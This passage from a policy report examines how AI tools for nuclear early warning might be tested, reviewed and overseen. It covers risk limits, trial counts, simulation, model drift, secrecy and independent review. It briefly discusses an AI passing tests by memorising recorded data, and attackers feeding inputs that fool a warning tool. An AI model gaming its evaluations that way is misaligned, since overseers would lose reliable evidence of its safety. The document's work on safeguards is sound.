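| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 memo | Measure how often the AI invents information, test it with tired or distracted operators, and simulate attacks on it | Presumably STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office, which would apply the framework |
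| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 report | Test the AI and its users together for one specific job, and repeat the review before giving it a more sensitive one | Whoever must authorise the new job |
| Su and colleagues | Set stricter standards for riskier uses and consider a shutdown mechanism | National regulators |
| Firebreaks | Choose from a menu of safeguards that specialists have tried out in tabletop exercises | Not yet specified |

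The 2025 memo is the most specific about which institutions would be responsible. STRATCOM, DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. STRATCOM understands nuclear operations best, but it would be judging tools that it wanted to use. Its officers should help design the tests, but someone outside the command should decide whether a tool has passed.

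The federation's 2026 report is more useful on what to test. Participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate of quality would be little evidence of how well a model would do a particular nuclear job. The report also warns about function creep, in which an agency buys a tool for one purpose and gradually comes to use it for a more dangerous one. For instance, a missile-defence centre that wanted to send its AI alerts to a nuclear warning centre would need a new review, new tests and new authorisation.

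There is still time to write such rules into new equipment. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop thought much of the command system was too old to run modern AI immediately.

Su and colleagues take the idea of stricter standards for riskier uses from the European Union's AI Act, and their shutdown mechanism from a commitment that large technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Shutting down a faulty planning tool is fairly simple, but shutting down a warning tool could leave officers without warning information during an attack. The mechanism would be safe only if officers could return at once to displays that didn't depend on the tool. Otherwise an intruder could trigger the shutdown to cut off that information deliberately.

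The Firebreaks project plans to test its safeguards in the American context first, and then ask specialists on other nuclear-armed states whether the safeguards would work there. The project's description gives this method but doesn't name any of the safeguards, so officials can't yet use it to decide about an AI tool. Testing the safeguards themselves is still a good idea, because officers might ignore or work around a rule that looks sensible on paper.

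### One tool and five questions

Suppose a warning centre wants to install an AI tool that merges satellite and radar tracks into one picture and gives a confidence score for whether an attack is under way. The manufacturer reports 99.9 per cent accuracy. An official asks some of the European Leadership Network's questions, shortened here, and gets these invented answers.

| Question | Answer | Decision |
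|---|---|---|
| Has the state tested the tool thoroughly for this use? | It tracked real test flights and space launches well, but every attack in the tests was simulated | The tool may track missiles but may not declare an attack |
| Which functions need a backup? | The centre planned to retire its separate satellite and radar displays | No installation unless the centre keeps both |
| How do testers look for weaknesses that hackers could exploit? | By altering the radar feed, they changed how the tool read the satellite data | The tool receives copies of the data and can't send anything to the separate displays |
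| Are there measurable signs of overreliance? | Officers caught 90 of 100 planted false tracks with separate displays, but only 60 with the merged picture | Officers read the separate displays first |
| What triggers an audit of the tool's output? | Nothing | Staff investigate every disagreement between the tool and a separate display |

The centre could still use the tool, but only to show officers where to look.

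A less careful official could approve the tool using the same questions. The official could cite "99.9 per cent accuracy" as the answer on testing and officers' ability to switch the tool off as the answer on backup. The framework has no pass mark that would rule out either answer. Its questions on malfunction also don't directly cover whether two supposedly independent sensors depend on the same model, so someone who knew little about AI could miss the most serious problem.

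The questions are open-ended partly by design. Bianco and Paul, who wrote the report that accompanies the framework, intended them for governments that are less willing to adopt its recommendations. Such a government could use the questions in private without admitting a weakness or negotiating with anyone. It would benefit from adding a few that are harder to evade, such as "If this tool is wrong, which display will still be right?"

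### A numerical limit on accidents

Saltini and Pan base their proposed limit for accidental launches on the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators used to prescribe safety features without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study estimated the probabilities of sequences of failures, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led regulators to expand that research. By 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than a 1 in 1 million chance per year that a reactor would release a large amount of radioactive material.

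This kind of rule specifies a result and leaves the method open. The regulator gives the example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or uses an automatic device. This flexibility is attractive for AI because a list of required features could soon be out of date.

To apply the limit, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with one error and branches wherever a safeguard might catch it. Suppose an AI system falsely reports an attack once every ten years. An automatic cross-check misses 1 in 100 of these reports, officers looking at the original data miss 1 in 10 of those that get past it, and the leader orders a launch in 1 in 100 of the remaining cases. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1 million. That is ten times the limit of 1 in 10 million that Saltini and Pan suggest, so officials would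 have to remove the AI system or strengthen one of the checks.

If the cross-check used the same AI model as the original report, it might miss half the false reports instead of 1 in 100. The risk would then be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000 a year. Even rough figures can therefore show which safeguard matters most. Analysts would repeat the calculation for every other initial error they could think of, such as a forged message or a corrupted database, and add up the results, though the total would leave out any errors nobody had thought of.

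If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met the limit, the combined chance of an accidental launch would still be about 1 in 1.1 million a year. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that even the lowest achievable risk might be unacceptable. They think trying to calculate it would still be worthwhile, because doing so would show how little protection a promise of human control gives by itself.

### Why 300,000 clean trials are needed

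Most of the figures for AI in nuclear warning would have to come from tests. Reactor engineers can use records of how often pumps and valves have failed in many power stations, but no comparable records exist for AI in nuclear warning.

If a tool fails each trial with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 with one failure.

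Software might get through that many simulated trials in a few days, but testing it together with officers would take far longer. A crew running ten-minute trials eight hours a day would complete 48 a day and need 6,250 days, or about 17 years without a day off. Fifty crews could finish in 125 days, but by then each crew would have seen thousands of test alarms and might no longer react like officers facing their first real one.

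Testing each safeguard separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole chain, but the results can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently, which separate tests cannot establish. If three safeguards each pass 300 trials, each probably fails less than 1 time in 100. Assuming independence, multiplying the three rates gives 1 in 1 million after 900 trials. Testing the whole chain to that standard would take about 3 million trials.

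A numerical limit is therefore much better for rejecting a system than for approving one. If a tool failed only once in 100,000 trials, testers would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any failure in the first 1,000, so even one failure that early would be a good reason to stop.

### Simulations, live data and updates

These trials would have to rely entirely on simulated attacks. Developers understand the physics of missile flight well and can compare simulated launches with real test flights. They know much less about the decoys, jamming and tactics that an enemy would save for a real attack.

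Running the simulation more times doesn't solve this problem. Suppose experts think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simulation omits something that would make the tool fail 1 time in 1,000. The tool's expected failure rate is then at least 1 in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.001), even if it passes a billion simulated trials.

Simulation is far better for finding faults, because a failure reveals a fault even if the scenario was unlikely. Testers could cut off a satellite feed halfway through an attack, add the radar echo of a rising moon, or play something like the 1979 training tape into the live system. They could also repeat a scenario with small changes to find where the tool starts to fail.

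There is plenty of real data for testing how often a new tool raises false alarms. The centre could run the tool alongside the existing system without showing its output to the officers on duty. Sodders reported more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and at that rate the tool would process 300,000 in just under four years. Real launches are much scarcer, at about five a month, so collecting the 300 needed to show that the tool misses fewer than 1 in 100 would take five years. Both tests would take longer than this, because events on the same day share weather and sensors and are not fully independent.

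Updates make testing harder, since results for one version may not apply to the next. If developers changed the model every three months, each version would process about 19,500 events. A version that raised no false alarms in that time would show a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 6,500. Testers could save time by replaying several years of recorded data through each new version. Developers would have to keep those recordings out of the training data, or the model might pass by memorising them.

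It would be sensible to freeze the version used for nuclear warning, allow perhaps one update a year, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails. A frozen model would still need repeated tests, because its performance can decline without any update when the incoming data change. The federation's 2026 report also recommends testing for this decline, known as model drift.

### Secrecy

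Independent experts outside government may never see the results of these tests. The U.S. Code's *Form of certifications regarding the safety or reliability of the nuclear weapons stockpile* requires the defence and energy secretaries to submit such certifications to the president only in classified form. There is good reason to keep AI tests secret too, since a list of inputs that fool a warning tool would help an attacker. But secrecy can hide a weak review or a recommendation that nobody carried out.

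NTI recommends that fail-safe reviews be independent and include scientists and people from private companies, at an appropriate level of classification. Some of them would need security clearances, and the reviewers should be able to report to Congress without the Pentagon's approval. The government could publish the date of each review, its members' names, the questions they examined, and how many of their recommendations it had carried out, without revealing any specific weakness.

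There are precedents for publishing more. The U.S. Department of Defense (2014) summarized an internal and an external review of its nuclear forces. It kept the internal report classified but disclosed that it had found systemic problems. The department also said that the two reviews agreed, but outsiders had to take this on trust. Senators Hart and Goldwater went further in 1980 by publishing a report that explained how the false alarms had happened in enough detail for outsiders to learn from them.

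### Who is qualified to review

NTI observes that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. Participants in the federation's 2026 meeting described the same gap. The 2025 memo suggests adding DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior defence and energy officials that oversees modernisation. The 2026 report calls for secure ways for AI developers, military operators and national laboratories to work together.

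A panel of AI specialists and nuclear officers may still fail to examine how a software error would change nuclear procedure, because the specialists might defer to the officers on procedure and the officers to the specialists on software. Engineers from the company that built a model would know it best, but they shouldn't decide whether their employer's product passes, so the government also needs its own testers.

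An outside team can check a review panel's competence by planting faults in a test copy of the system. Suppose the team plants 20 faults and the panel finds 15, along with 30 genuine faults that nobody had known about. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the panel has found about three-quarters of them, so there are about 40 in total and 10 remain. Genuine faults may well be harder to find, which would make 10 an underestimate. Even so, a panel that missed most of the planted faults would not be ready to approve the system.

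### Reassuring other states

NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that governments can conduct fail-safe reviews without negotiating first. But an American review won't do much to reassure Russia or China, because they can't read the classified findings and have little reason to trust a summary.

A successful review could worry a rival. Changes that help the system carry out a valid order on time make retaliation more certain, but they could also make a first strike easier. Governments that publicise a review should therefore emphasise the changes that prevent mistaken or unauthorised launches.

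Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states that already cooperate on strategy could develop a common framework for assessing AI risks, much as some have worked together on the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Adversaries are unlikely to share test results, but they could exchange the questions their reviewers ask. For example, the United States would benefit if Chinese reviewers asked which display would still be right when an AI tool was wrong, even if China kept the answer secret.
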